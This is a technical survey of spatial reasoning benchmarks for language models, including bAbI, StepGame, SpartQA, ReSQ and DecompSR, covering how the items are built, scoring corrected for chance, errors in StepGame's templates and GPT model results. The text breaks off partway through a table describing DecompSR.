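# Spatial reasoning benchmarks for language models: StepGame, SpartQA and generalisation to realistic descriptions

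## What a text-only test of spatial reasoning measures

A text-only test of spatial reasoning gives a language model a written description of a scene, usually called the story, without a picture. The model then answers a question about where things are, such as "Is the mug to the left of the lamp?" or "Where is the box relative to the chair?" Researchers have used such tests since 2015. In most of them a program writes the story, because a program that lays out a scene can also compute the right answers, and can do so for many thousands of scenes with almost no human effort. People describe rooms and photographs rather differently, so it is still an open question how well a score on program-written text predicts performance on text that people write.

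### One scene, written twice

Take a made-up example, which comes from no dataset. Templated text, meaning sentences that a program makes by filling names and relations into fixed patterns, might describe a desk like this:

> The mug is to the left of the laptop. The lamp is to the right of the laptop.

A person might write:

> My laptop sits in the middle of the desk with a mug on its left. There's a small lamp on the other side.

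In both versions the mug is to the left of the lamp, but neither states this. A reader has to do three things to infer it.

1. **Work out which object each phrase means.** In the templated version every object has one name. In the other version "its" stands for the laptop, and "the other side" is the other side of the laptop. When two phrases stand for the same object, linguists call this coreference.
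2. **Extract the stated relations.** Both versions yield left(mug, laptop) and right(lamp, laptop), where left(A, B) means that A is to the left of B. The person never used the word "right", so the reader has to get it from "on its left" and "the other side".
3. **Compose them.** If the lamp is to the right of the laptop, the laptop is to the left of the lamp. The mug is to the left of the laptop, so it is also to the left of the lamp. This step is identical for the two versions.

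A wrong yes-or-no answer doesn't show which step failed. Mirzaee and Kordjamshidi's *Dual-Phase Models for Extracting Information and Symbolic Reasoning* includes an error that is easy to trace. A photo caption describes a room with two single beds, a night table between them and a picture on the wall above the beds, and the question is whether the beds are below the picture. A language model turned the caption into formal relations, and a symbolic solver, which is a logic program, derived the answer from them. When the language model was BERT, which is older and fairly small, it treated "a picture" and "the beds" as one object. One of the solver's queries therefore became whether an object was below itself, and the solver answered no. GPT-3.5 kept the beds and the picture separate and extracted that the picture is above the beds, so the solver, using the same reasoning rules, answered yes.

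Rajpal, Premsri and Kordjamshidi (2026), in *Spatial Reasoning via Modality Switching Between Language and Symbolic Representations*, make a similar separation when they score the difficulty of single questions. Their score has seven terms, including one each for coreference, hard wording (such as clock-face directions) and the length of the reasoning chain. The terms for coreference and hard wording aren't fully separate, since the measure of hard wording also counts phrases that depend on coreference.

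Benchmarks usually report the length of the chain in hops. A hop is one stated relation that the reader must use to reach the answer, so the desk question needs two. Rajpal and colleagues count up to ten hops in StepGame questions, seven in SpaRTUN and two in ReSQ, a set of questions about human-written descriptions. The lower count does not mean that ReSQ is the easiest, because hops include only stated relations and people leave many relations unstated. These implicit relations can follow from logic, as with the mug and the lamp, or from common knowledge, as with the mug and the desk. Anyone would say the mug is on the desk, though no sentence puts it there. *Neuro-symbolic Training for Reasoning over Spatial Language* (2024) gives no hop count for the ReSQ questions that need complex reasoning and common knowledge, and labels their depth "unclassified".

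Wording and chain length can also vary independently, as they do in the more than five million items generated for *DecompSR* (McPheat, Kaur and colleagues, 2025). Language models did fairly well when the wording changed, and much less well when the chains grew longer or when invented words replaced the words for directions. But the wording varied only through new object names, translations into Swedish and Hindi, and about twenty templates per direction. These changes don't make it hard to tell which object a phrase refers to, so the result bears mainly on the second and third steps.

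### Kinds of relation and kinds of question

These datasets use three families of relation. Directions are left, right, above, below, in front and behind, and they need a frame of reference, which is a viewpoint or a set of axes that fixes what "left" means. Distances are usually just near and far. The third family is contact and containment, and most datasets with such relations borrow from RCC-8, a formal system of eight relations between regions. *QSTRBench* (Cohn and Blackwell, 2026) explains that any two regions stand in exactly one of the eight. The wordings in the table are examples from *Transfer Learning with Synthetic Corpora for Spatial Role Labeling and Reasoning* (Mirzaee and Kordjamshidi, 2022), which introduced SpaRTUN and ReSQ.

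| RCC-8 relation | Meaning for regions A and B | Example wording |
|---|---|---|
| DC (disconnected) | A and B do not touch | disjoint |
| EC (externally connected) | A and B touch but do not overlap | touching |
| PO (partially overlapping) | A and B overlap, and neither contains the other | overlapped |
| EQ (equal) | A and B are the same region | equal |
| TPP (tangential proper part) | A lies inside B and touches its edge | covered by |
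| NTPP (non-tangential proper part) | A lies inside B, clear of its edge | in, inside |
| TPPi (converse of TPP) | B lies inside A and touches its edge | covers |
| NTPPi (converse of NTPP) | B lies inside A, clear of its edge | has |

The SpaRTUN paper gives different rules for combining different families of spatial relations. Direction and containment relations are transitive, so if A is left of B and B is left of C, then A is left of C. Distance relations are not, because A can be near B and B near C without A being near C. Near, far and touching are symmetric, so if A is near B, then B is near A. Another rule combines containment with direction, so that if A is inside box X, X is in front of box Y, and Y contains B, then A is in front of B.

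Many pairs of spatial relations don't determine a third. Two apples in the same box, for example, can stand in any relation to each other. In general, composing two relations gives a set of possible relations, which may contain only one or all of them. *SPARTQA* (Mirzaee, Rajaby Faghihi and colleagues, 2021), which introduces a benchmark about coloured shapes, allows for this. In one example, a blue circle is above a big triangle, and a square is to the left of the triangle. The correct answer to "Is the square to the left of the circle?" is "do not know", because the circle's horizontal position isn't specified.

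Nearly every benchmark uses yes/no (YN) questions, find-relation (FR) questions, or both. A YN question asks whether a given relation holds, and an FR question asks which relation or relations hold between two objects. StepGame has only FR questions, each with exactly one right answer out of nine. An FR question in SpaRTUN can have several right answers at once, such as left, below and far. SpartQA uses both types and two others.

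### Realistic scenes and realistic language

"Realistic" can refer to the scene or to the language, and a description can be realistic in one but not the other. For example, a program can write stilted sentences about a believable kitchen, or a person can describe triangles in ordinary English.

StepGame (Shi, Zhang and Lipani, 2022) places named points on a grid and describes them with templates. In SpartQA-Human, the hand-written part of SpartQA, student volunteers wrote the stories and questions, but the scenes are made of artificial shapes. RoomSpace, from *Reframing Spatial Reasoning Evaluation in Language Models* (Li, Hogg and Cohn, 2024), has more realistic scenes, set in simulated furnished rooms, but its text is generated. Of these benchmarks, only ReSQ uses human descriptions of real photographs.

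| Dataset | Scene | Language |
|---|---|---|
| StepGame | points on a grid | templated |
| SpartQA-Human | artificial shapes | human |
| RoomSpace | simulated 3D rooms | generated |
| ReSQ | photographs | human |

The scene determines which inferences are valid. On a grid like StepGame's, "left" means one step to the left in the same row. Li and colleagues object that in ordinary use, "A is east of B" means only that A is further east than B, by any distance, and the two need not be level. The grid convention guarantees a unique answer to every question, but it also allows conclusions that a careful reader would not draw from a description of a real room.

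The templates in StepGame name each object plainly, but the generated text in SpartQA and SpaRTUN can be harder to follow than what a person would write. Li and colleagues quote a SpaRTUN story full of phrases like "medium orange apple number two", with the facts in random order and no overview of what is in which box. A referring expression (a phrase that picks out an object) can also contain another one, as in SpartQA's "the circle which is above the black triangle". So a model can do badly on generated text for reasons that would matter little with human text, and vice versa.

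A direct comparison between benchmarks such as StepGame and ReSQ is hard to interpret because they differ in scenes, language, number of hops and answer format. SpartQA allows a tighter comparison because its program-written and human-written stories are based on the same collection of images.

### The bAbI tasks

This line of work started with bAbI, a set of twenty small question-answering tasks that Weston, Bordes and colleagues built at Facebook AI Research and described in *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (2015). As in software testing, each task was meant to check one skill in the simplest possible way, so that a failure would point to a specific gap. Two of the tasks are spatial. In Task 17, a model reads a description of the relative positions of a few coloured shapes and answers yes/no questions about them. In Task 19, it reads which rooms lie north, south, east or west of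 which others, and gives the route from one room to another, such as "west, north".

In one of the published samples for bAbI's task 17, a red square is on top of a blue square and a triangle is to the right of the blue square. The question is whether the red square is to the left of the triangle. bAbI's answer is "yes", but SpartQA's answer for the mirror image of this arrangement is "do not know". The "yes" is safe only if the red square is in the same column as the blue one, which the grid behind the task ensures but the text doesn't state. A model that has learned bAbI's convention would therefore get the SpartQA question wrong, even though it combined the relations correctly by that convention.

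The two spatial tasks were among the hardest in the set. Weston and colleagues tried several memory networks, which are neural networks that store the sentences of a story and look them up. With 1,000 training questions per task, the best of them scored 65% on task 17 and 36% on task 19. The passing score was 95%, and these networks fell short of it even with 10,000 training questions. Seven years later, Shi and colleagues trained six models on 10,000 questions per task. All six scored above 97% on task 17. Shi and colleagues' own model scored 99.88% on that task and 99.98% on task 19.

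Shi and colleagues then checked how many test items also appeared in the training set. For task 17, 23.2% did. Task 19 adds irrelevant sentences to its stories, so two items can look different but pose the same problem. When the researchers reduced each task 19 item to its question and the sentences needed to answer it, 80.2% of the test items matched one in the training set.

Those figures are damaging, but copying can't fully explain the scores. Even if every error the best model made fell on an item without a match, it would still have been right on about 99.8% of the unmatched items in task 17 and 99.9% in task 19. The better explanation is that the unmatched items were hardly new either. Every story used the same few names and four directions, with fixed wording, and the answer depended on one or two sentences. Shi and colleagues also cite earlier work in which accuracy fell sharply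 when unfamiliar names appeared in the test. Removing duplicates would therefore have fixed only part of the problem, and a near-perfect score on bAbI is weak evidence of general spatial reasoning. Weston and colleagues had themselves warned that the tasks were no substitute for real data.

### Correcting for chance

The early bAbI scores of 65% and 36% also show why raw accuracy misleads. Task 17 offers two answers, so a model that has understood nothing gets about half of them right. Task 19 offers many possible routes. The usual reference point is the majority baseline, the score from always giving the most common answer. In the SpaRTUN paper, Mirzaee and Kordjamshidi put it at 51.9% for task 17 and 10.6% for task 19. A simple correction rescales the score so that the baseline becomes 0 and a perfect result becomes 1:

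corrected score = (score − baseline) / (100 − baseline)

For task 17 this gives (65 − 51.9) / (100 − 51.9), or 0.27. For task 19 it gives (36 − 10.6) / (100 − 10.6), or 0.28. The memory network's raw scores on the two tasks differ by 29 points, but its adjusted scores are nearly equal. A model that does worse than the baseline gets a negative value.

Accuracy on StepGame can't be compared directly with accuracy on yes/no questions, because a blind guess is right 11.1% of the time among StepGame's nine answers and 50% of the time on a yes/no question. On a scale where chance is 0 and a perfect score is 1, an accuracy of 60% becomes 0.55 on StepGame but only 0.20 on yes/no questions. Baselines can also differ within a single dataset. On SpartQA-Human, the majority baseline is 24.52% for find-relation (FR) questions and 53.60% for yes/no (YN) questions.

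The choice of baseline matters most where an answer can contain several relations. Cohn and Blackwell treat a guess as a random pick among all non-empty sets of relations. SpaRTUN's FR answers draw on fifteen relations, so a random guess would be right about once in 33,000 tries. Mirzaee and Kordjamshidi report in their work on symbolic reasoning that always giving the most common answer, the majority baseline, scores 14.23% on those questions. The majority baseline is higher here and is the better one to subtract from a model's score.

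The correction accounts only for guessing. Two corrected scores can still differ because one dataset has longer chains, or because its training items resemble its test items. A corrected score of 1 is also not always achievable. Two volunteers who answered 100 of the ReSQ test questions agreed with the official answers 90.38% of the time, which is a corrected score of 0.81 given the majority baseline of 50.21%.

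## StepGame: chains of templated sentences on a grid

Shi and colleagues built StepGame to fix the faults they found in bAbI's two spatial tasks. It uses 26 names, eight directions and about 25 wordings for each direction, and some questions require ten hops of reasoning. The text is still generated from templates, and the scenes are still points on a grid.

### How the program makes an item

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, wrote the wordings by describing how two objects in a picture were placed. Shi and colleagues discarded the bad descriptions and showed the good ones to the next round of workers, who had to write something different. They repeated this until workers produced nothing new, then adapted the wordings for one direction to the others. This gave them 23 templates each for left and right, 27 each for above and below, and 26 for each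 of the four diagonals. *Coupling Large Language Models with Logic Programming for Robust and General Reasoning* (Yang, Ishay and Lee, 2023) lists several for the upper right, including "C is directly north east of D" and "C is above D at 2 o'clock".

To make an item at level k, the program goes through these steps:

1. It draws k + 1 different letters from the alphabet and puts them in a row.
2. For each neighbouring pair it draws one of the eight directions, so that k relations link the letters into a chain.
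3. It picks two letters from anywhere in the chain for the question.
4. It turns each relation into a sentence with a randomly chosen template, and shuffles the k sentences.
5. It works out the answer from the chain.

There are nine possible answers: the eight directions and "overlap", which means that the two letters share a point. The program never picks "overlap" as a relation in step 2, so it can only arise over two or more hops, when a chain doubles back onto a point that another letter already occupies.

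Because of step 3, the two letters may be next to each other in the chain even when the chain is long. So k is the largest number of hops a question could need, and most questions need fewer.

The test items also contain distracting sentences, which Shi and colleagues call noise and which don't change the right answer. Irrelevant noise attaches new letters to the chain as side branches. Disconnected noise is a separate chain of new letters. Supporting noise adds letters and relations that may create a second route between letters on the original chain, and the program uses it only when that chain has more than two letters.

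StepGame's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models, includes a one-hop item with two distractors. The question is where B is relative to J. One sentence places J diagonally above and to the right of B, so B is to the lower left of J. The first distractor places S above and to the left of J, which is irrelevant to the question. The second relates V to A, neither of which is linked to B or J.

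### How many items are possible

bAbI had so few distinct problems that many test items also turned up in training. Shi and colleagues give a formula for the number of different StepGame items at each level, before any choice of wording or noise:

N(k) = (k+1)! · C(26, k+1) · 16^k · (k!/2) · 2 · C(k+1, 2)

Here C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r things from n. For k = 1 the parts work out as follows.

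| Factor | What it counts | Value for k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| (k+1)! · C(26, k+1) | rows of k+1 different letters | 650 |
| 16^k | eight directions per link, each statable from either end | 16 |
| k!/2 | orders of the sentences, halved | 1/2 |
| 2 · C(k+1, 2) | pairs to ask about, in either direction | 2 |

The factor of 1/2 is included because a chain read from its other end is the same chain. For k = 1, the product is 650 × 16 × 1/2 × 2 = 10,400. It rises to about 24 million for k = 2 and about 53 billion for k = 3.

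So leakage should be a problem only at k = 1. Shi and colleagues compared the training and test items without their templates and noise, and found that 1.09% of the test items had a match in training, all of them at k = 1. It isn't clear why the overlap was so small. The training set has 10,000 items at that level, and 10,000 random draws from 10,400 possibilities would cover about 62% of them. Whatever the reason, the k = 1 questions are weak evidence that a model can handle new content.

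### Solving a three-hop question

Each direction is one step on the grid. Right is (1, 0), left is (−1, 0), above is (0, 1) and below is (0, −1). A diagonal combines two of these, so upper-left is (−1, 1). To find where P is relative to Q, a solver adds up the steps along the chain from Q to P and keeps only the sign of each coordinate. In the notation of *Writing Weights or Training Them?* (2026), the answer is (sgn(dx), sgn(dy)), where d is the position of P minus the position of Q.

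Li, Hogg and Cohn (2024), in *Advancing Spatial Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used a five-sentence StepGame story in their prompts for GPT models. The question is where E is relative to Y. In paraphrase, the story runs:

| Sentence | Use |
|---|---|
| E is directly above W. | E = W + (0, 1) |
| E is to the upper right of I. | not needed |
| W is to the upper left of C. | W = C + (−1, 1) |
| Y is to the left of L. | not needed |
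| Y is below C. | C = Y + (0, 1) |

If Y is at (0, 0), then C is at (0, 1), W is at (−1, 2) and E is at (−1, 3). E's first coordinate is negative and its second is positive, so E is to the upper left of Y. Answering the question requires only three of the story's five sentences, so a reader has to ignore the two at the ends of the chain even though the story has no added noise.

A person can work out the answer on squared paper in a minute. Shi and colleagues call the task trivial for humans, but Li and colleagues thought that people would probably also struggle with the longest chains, on which GPT-4 did poorly.

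Direction words have a stricter meaning in the story than in the answer. In the story, "upper left" means exactly one step left and one step up, but in the answer it covers any position further left and further up. E is one column left and three rows up, so "upper left" is the correct answer, but adding that answer to the story as a sixth sentence would contradict the other five.

### What the unit grid assumes

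If the two sentences of a StepGame story are "A is to the right of B" and "B is to the left of C", then A and C are both one step to the right of B on the grid. They are on the same point, so the correct answer is "overlap".

In ordinary English, if the bakery is to the right of the station and the station is to the left of the school, the bakery and the school are both somewhere to the right of the station. Either could be further along, and hardly anyone would conclude that they stand on the same spot.

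Rizvi, Zhu and Gurevych (2024), in *SpaRC and SpaRP*, identify the assumptions that make StepGame's answers valid. Objects are points without size. A stated direction is the complete direction, so "right" means right and level. Each step is one unit long unless the text specifies another length. In their example, if Harry is 3 units left of Hermione and Hermione is 5 units right of Ron, then Harry is 2 units right of Ron. Without the distances, a reader couldn't tell whether Harry or Ron is further to the right.

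The assumption about complete directions matters even when a chain never doubles back. Under StepGame's rules, "A is left of B and B is above C" implies that A is to the upper left of C. Under SpaRTUN's rules, it implies no direction between A and C, as Rizvi and colleagues point out, because A might be far below B as well as to its left. Some StepGame templates specify that two objects are on the same horizontal plane, while others only place one object to the right of the other, but the program treats them as equivalent.

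It's possible to count how often the unit length decides the answer. The program draws the directions independently, so a two-hop path has 8 × 8 = 64 equally likely combinations. In 32 of them the two steps pull in opposite directions on at least one axis, as in the bakery example, and the result on that axis depends on the steps being equally long. The share rises quickly with the number of hops:

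| Hops | Answers that depend on the unit length |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 80% |
| 4 | 92% |
| 5 | 97% |

These figures are still based on StepGame's convention that "right" means exactly level. Without it, even fewer answers would follow from the text. The worked example above is one of the minority of three-hop questions that can be answered without assuming the unit length, although it does require "below" to mean straight below.

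A model trained on tens of thousands of StepGame items can learn the convention from the answers, but one that only gets a prompt has much less information about it and will often find no definite answer if it reads the sentences as ordinary English. Li and colleagues explained the grid and listed the nine offsets in their step-by-step prompt for the GPT models, but their basic prompt had only worked examples and a key to clock positions and compass points. Explaining the grid may therefore account for some of the step-by-step prompt's advantage.

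### What varies and what stays easy

StepGame has two adjustable settings, the length of the chain and the amount of distraction. The sentences are always shuffled, so for any question of more than one hop, a model has to find which sentences connect. In their RoomSpace paper, Li and colleagues argue that this search, rather than the spatial reasoning, is the main difficulty of StepGame.

In StepGame, it is trivial to tell which object a phrase refers to, because each object is named by a single capital letter that stays the same throughout the story. There are no ambiguous pronouns or nested referring expressions. In *DepWiGNN*, Li, Deng and Lam (2023) built a neural network that reasons over a graph of the objects in a story. Their program found the objects in StepGame by locating single capital letters, but they had to write small grammars to find those in SpaRTUN and ReSQ.

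It also has no containment or contact, so models never need the rules for boxes and their contents. Because every link has an exact offset, no story leaves out information that a question needs. "Do not know" isn't among the nine answers, and a model isn't specifically penalised for always committing to a direction. People's descriptions of rooms and photographs have all the features that StepGame lacks, so a high StepGame score doesn't show how a model would cope with them.

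### The 2022 results

Shi and colleagues trained five existing neural networks and a new one, TP-MANN (Tensor Product-based Memory-Augmented Neural Network), on items without noise from k = 1 to k = 5. They then tested each model on items with noise from k = 1 to k = 10. Both the training and test sets had 10,000 items per level.

TP-MANN turns each sentence into vectors for the objects and the relation, and stores their products in a memory. It then goes over the memory several times, adding links inferred from the stored ones and replacing old entries. Finally, it uses the question to look up an answer.

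The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs, for TP-MANN and for the best and weakest of the older networks, TPR-RNN and RN. The second and third columns follow from how the program picks its questions, if every pair of letters in the original chain is equally likely. They aren't from the paper.

| k | Average hops | One-hop questions | TP-MANN | TPR-RNN | RN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
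| 1 | 1.0 | 100% | 85.77 | 70.29 | 22.64 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 67% | 60.31 | 46.03 | 17.08 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 50% | 50.18 | 36.14 | 15.08 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 40% | 37.45 | 26.82 | 12.84 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 33% | 31.25 | 24.77 | 11.52 |
| 6 | 2.7 | 29% | 28.53 | 22.25 | 11.12 |
| 7 | 3.0 | 25% | 26.45 | 19.88 | 11.53 |
| 8 | 3.3 | 22% | 23.67 | 15.45 | 11.21 |
| 9 | 3.7 | 20% | 22.52 | 13.01 | 11.13 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 18% | 21.46 | 12.65 | 11.34 |

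By k = 5, RN's accuracy is close to the chance level of 11.1%. Three of the other older networks are also within about a percentage point of chance by k = 10. TP-MANN's chance-corrected score falls from 0.84 at k = 1 to 0.23 at k = 5 and 0.12 at k = 10.

Even the k = 1 scores are far below those on bAbI. RN scored 97.33% on bAbI's task 17 and 22.64% here, while STM, another of the older networks, scored 97.80% and 53.42%. Yet a k = 1 question involves no composition, since a model only has to find one sentence, understand it and perhaps reverse it. The extra names, the varied wording and the unfamiliar distractors could each account for the drop, and the noisy test alone can't separate their effects.

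The value k is only the maximum number of reasoning steps, so the rest of the table is not a curve of accuracy against the number of steps a question needs. Cohn and Blackwell note that many k = 10 items are easier than they would be if all ten steps were necessary. If every pair of entities is equally likely to be asked about, only one k = 10 question in 55 needs all ten steps, and the average is four.

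TP-MANN's accuracy on one-hop questions almost certainly fell between k = 1 and k = 5. A third of the questions at k = 5 need only one hop. If TP-MANN still answered 85.77% of those correctly, as it did at k = 1, they alone would account for 28.6 points of its 31.25% overall accuracy. Its accuracy on the remaining questions would then be only about 4%, much worse than guessing. The longer stories made it harder to find and use even a single relevant sentence, so some of the errors that look like failures to chain relations are failures to find the right sentence.

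The results for k = 6 to k = 10 need a similar adjustment. Shi and colleagues present them as a test of generalisation to larger problems than any in training, and TP-MANN's scores decline gradually after k = 5. But only about 5% of the questions at k = 6 and 27% at k = 10 need more than five hops, so these levels mostly test whether a model can handle longer stories, and are a weaker test of whether it can carry out longer derivations than those in training.

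Shi and colleagues also varied how many passes TP-MANN makes over its memory. Extra passes helped most on long stories, and the network needed fewer than k passes for a story with k relations. They suggest that the network may perform several inferences in parallel. That could be right, but most questions need fewer than k hops, so fewer passes might be enough even if each handled a single step.

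The 2022 figures are now mainly of historical interest. They predate the discovery of errors in StepGame's templates, and Li and colleagues noted a year later in the *DepWiGNN* paper that pretrained language models such as BERT had overtaken TP-MANN.

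## The errors found in StepGame and what remained after correction

In one StepGame story, J and Y are horizontal and J is to the right of Y. The question is where Y is relative to J, and the correct answer is "left", but the dataset gives "right". Yang and colleagues found this error and many like it in 2023, and Li and colleagues then traced the errors to the sentence templates.

### Fourteen faulty templates

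StepGame's program computes each answer from the directions it sampled, not from the sentences that express them. If a template has its two objects the wrong way round, or is listed under the wrong direction, the text and the answer disagree. Li and colleagues checked 214 templates and found faults in 14. Only the lists for "above" and "left" had no faults.

Nine of the 14 swap the objects. For example, the program could write "Q and P are parallel, and Q is to the right of P" to express that P is to the right of Q. Swapping the names back fixes these.

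The other five entries come from four wordings that are harder to fix. One names the same object twice, and another has a fixed "Object A" where a name from the story should be, so a reader can't tell what the second object is. The last two wordings appear under several directions. A sentence placing Q above and to the right of P at about 45 degrees could stand for upper right, lower right or upper left. Li and colleagues couldn't tell which direction the program had used to compute the answer, so they removed all sentences with any of the four wordings.

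In the set without distracting sentences, 7.64% of the k = 1 stories contain a faulty sentence. Each extra sentence brings the same risk again, so the share of affected stories should be:

1 − (1 − 0.0764)^k

For k = 10 this gives 54.8%, close to the 54.29% that Li and colleagues counted. In the noisy stories, which have more sentences, the share rises from 20.43% at k = 1 to 74.21% at k = 10.

Dataset errors that accumulate like this can look like a reasoning failure. A model that read every sentence correctly and combined them perfectly would still lose marks, and might lose more as the stories got longer, depending on how often a faulty sentence changes the answer.

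### GPT-3 reads and a solver adds

Yang and colleagues' system makes it possible to estimate this. It divides the work between GPT-3 and a symbolic solver:

1. GPT-3 sees a few examples and then turns each sentence, one at a time, into a formal relation such as top_right("C", "D").
2. GPT-3 turns the question into a query about two objects.
3. The solver adds up the offsets between the two objects and reads off the direction, as in the three-hop example earlier.

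GPT-3 does no composition here. It couldn't translate clock positions from examples alone, but it could once the prompt listed what each number on the clock face means.

Yang and colleagues ran the system on 1,000 noisy items at each level. Its answers matched the dataset's 92.6% of the time at k = 1 and 88.3% at k = 10. They then checked the first 100 items at each of the ten levels by hand. The system's answer differed from the dataset's on 108 of these 1,000 items, and the dataset was wrong in 107 of those cases. The system therefore makes almost no errors, and the rate at which its answers differ from the dataset's is a fair estimate of the share of wrong answers in the data.

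| k | Clean stories with a faulty sentence | Noisy stories with a faulty sentence | System disagrees with the dataset (noisy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.64% | 20.43% | 7.4% |
| 2 | 15.03% | 30.19% | 10.1% |
| 3 | 20.87% | 34.59% | 10.9% |
| 4 | 26.39% | 48.18% | 6.2% |
| 5 | 32.54% | 57.13% | 7.1% |
| 6 | 37.66% | 61.14% | 8.4% |
| 7 | 41.71% | 63.60% | 8.8% |
| 8 | 47.20% | 69.45% | 9.6% |
| 9 | 51.50% | 72.84% | 11.0% |
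| 10 | 54.29% | 74.21% | 11.7% |

Wrong answers don't become far more common as stories get longer, even though faulty sentences do, because most sentences in a long story have no bearing on the question. Even when a direction is reversed in the chain of sentences linking the two objects, the answer often stays the same. For example, if an object is three columns to the right, reversing one "right" still leaves it one column to the right.

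The errors lower a perfect reader's score by 6 to 12 points at every level, but they explain only about four points of any decline between k = 1 and k = 10, so most of the decline in the models' scores is not due to the errors. When GPT-3 answered from worked examples without the solver, its score fell from 55% at k = 1 to 32% at k = 5. The score of the system with the solver didn't fall over that range.

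The errors did more damage to comparisons between models. Mirzaee and Kordjamshidi had trained a model on SpaRTUN and then on StepGame, and it scored 98.6% at k = 1. No model that read the sentences correctly could have scored that high. Yang and colleagues argue that training on StepGame taught the model to reproduce the dataset's errors. A model that is only prompted has little chance to learn these errors, so the uncorrected StepGame favours models trained on it.

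### ChatGPT on the flawed data

Bang, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2023), in *A Multitask, Multilingual, Multimodal Evaluation of ChatGPT on Reasoning, Hallucination, and Interactivity*, tested the December 2022 version of ChatGPT on the uncorrected items. ChatGPT got 19 of 30 right at k = 1 and 7 of 30 at k = 9. Errors in the dataset's answers would affect about two or three items in each group of 30, so they can't explain most of the failures. The small samples are a bigger problem, because a score of 19 out of 30 is compatible with a true accuracy between about 45% and 78%.

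Bang and colleagues also tested ChatGPT on 20 more one-hop items of each of three kinds. It got 17 of the 20 right when the text used plain words for left, right, above and below, 11 for diagonals and 5 for clock positions. They describe giving ChatGPT eight directions to choose from but don't mention a key to the clock face. GPT-3 stopped having trouble with clock positions once it was given such a key.

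One of the diagonal errors differs from the others because ChatGPT failed to reverse the stated direction. Told that W was to the lower left of I and asked where I was relative to W, it answered "lower-left". Li and colleagues' results suggest that this mistake was common. They asked two other OpenAI models to turn the 200 sound templates into formal relations. GPT-3.5 Turbo got 8 wrong and Davinci, the largest GPT-3 model, got 2 wrong. But on one-hop questions from the corrected data, the models scored only 62% and 77%. Beyond reading the sentence, a one-hop question requires little except sometimes reversing the relation, so failures to reverse it probably account for much of the gap.

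### A perfect score without a language model

When Li and colleagues ran GPT-3 with the solver on 1,000 corrected items, it made two errors. Both came from a sentence that places H between 2 and 3 on a clock face with E at its centre. GPT-3 took this to mean that H is to the right of E, while the dataset labels it upper right. GPT-3's reading is arguably better, because the point midway between 2 and 3 is 75 degrees clockwise from 12, which is closer to right (90 degrees) than to upper right (45 degrees).

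Li and colleagues then also replaced GPT-3, using a method that matches each sentence to a template and looks up that template's direction. Combined with the solver, this method scored 100% at every level.

A list of about 200 patterns and some addition are therefore enough for a perfect score on the corrected StepGame, because, as Rizvi and colleagues point out, the dataset gives every wording of "right" exactly the same meaning. A model trained on StepGame sees these patterns thousands of times, so its high score is weak evidence of anything beyond pattern matching. A model that only gets a prompt has to interpret the wordings itself and keep track of the steps, which is a real but narrow ability.

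Low scores are more informative. Capable models can read the sentences and the arithmetic is trivial, so a model that does badly is probably losing track of the chain or doesn't know the grid convention. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their matcher would need updating for every new wording, and they call for ways to generate more natural text.

Yang and colleagues' results on another dataset, CLUTRR, suggest that StepGame's sentences are easy to parse. CLUTRR tests models on family relationships, using short narratives written by crowd workers. GPT-3 made 21 parsing errors that led to wrong answers on 400 CLUTRR items, compared with one on the 1,000 StepGame items the researchers checked by hand. GPT-3 read a CLUTRR sentence in which Watt and Celestine ask "their mother" for permission as stating that one of them was the other's mother. That sentence doesn't name the mother, whereas every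 object in a StepGame story has a name.

### Putting the sentences in order

Li and colleagues also tested three OpenAI models without the solver, on corrected stories with no distracting sentences. They compared three ways of prompting.

- **Basic:** the prompt has five worked examples that give only the answers.
- **Chain of thought:** the model writes out its steps. For each one it looks for a sentence about the current object, restates it as a plain direction and calculates the next object's coordinates.
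- **Tree of thoughts:** GPT-4 first searches for a chain between the two objects. It proposes next links and rates each partial chain as "sure", "likely" or "impossible" to reach the target, and the program keeps the best three. The model under test then receives the finished chain and calculates the coordinates.

GPT-4 built the chains for all three models. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

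| Model and prompt | k=1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turbo, basic | 62 | 43 | 30 | 35 | 29 | 25 | 29 | 31 | 16 | 20 |
| Turbo, chain of thought | – | 34 | 40 | 36 | 28 | 28 | 26 | 31 | 25 | 24 |
| Turbo, tree of thoughts | – | – | 35 | 35 | 25 | 45 | 15 | 40 | 40 | 35 |
| Davinci, basic | 77 | 42 | 21 | 26 | 25 | 30 | 23 | 23 | 22 | 22 |
| Davinci, chain of thought | – | 48 | 53 | 46 | 46 | 48 | 40 | 45 | 41 | 32 |
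| Davinci, tree of thoughts | – | – | 65 | 50 | 45 | 60 | 50 | 50 | 55 | 50 |
| GPT-4, basic | 100 | 70 | 55 | 45 | 40 | 25 | 40 | 35 | 35 | 25 |
| GPT-4, chain of thought | – | 80 | 75 | 95 | 85 | 85 | 90 | 80 | 60 | 65 |
| GPT-4, tree of thoughts | – | – | 85 | 85 | 90 | 90 | 85 | 90 | 100 | 95 |

All the GPT-4 and tree-of-thoughts figures come from 20 items per level, so one item changes a score by five percentage points. Averages over k = 3 to k = 10 are safer to compare. GPT-4 averages 38% with the basic prompt, 79% with chain of thought and 90% with tree of thoughts. The corresponding averages are 24%, 44% and 53% for Davinci, and 27%, 30% and 34% for Turbo.

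Li and colleagues consider finding the chain among shuffled sentences the main difficulty of StepGame. GPT-4's results at k = 9 and k = 10 fit this view. The model scored 60% and 65% when it had to find the chain as it reasoned, and 100% and 95% when it was given a finished chain. Across all levels from k = 3, however, the finished chain added only 11 points. Chain of thought had already added 42, some of which may be due to the explanation of the grid in that prompt. The view fits the weaker models less well. Turbo got only about a third of the questions right even with GPT-4's chains, so it must also have had trouble with the coordinates.

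### DecompSR: varying one property at a time

*DecompSR*, which McPheat and colleagues released in November 2025, includes a more direct test of the chain-building explanation, giving models the same kind of story both in order and shuffled. It uses StepGame-like stories to vary four aspects of compositional reasoning separately.

| Aspect | What changes |
|---|---|
| Productivity | the number of hops, from 1 to 10, then 20, 50 and 100 |
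| Substitutivity | the names of the objects, or the language of the story |
| Systematicity | nonsense words replace the words for directions |
| Overgeneralisation | the examples in the prompt are ordered or free of noise, but the test stories are not |

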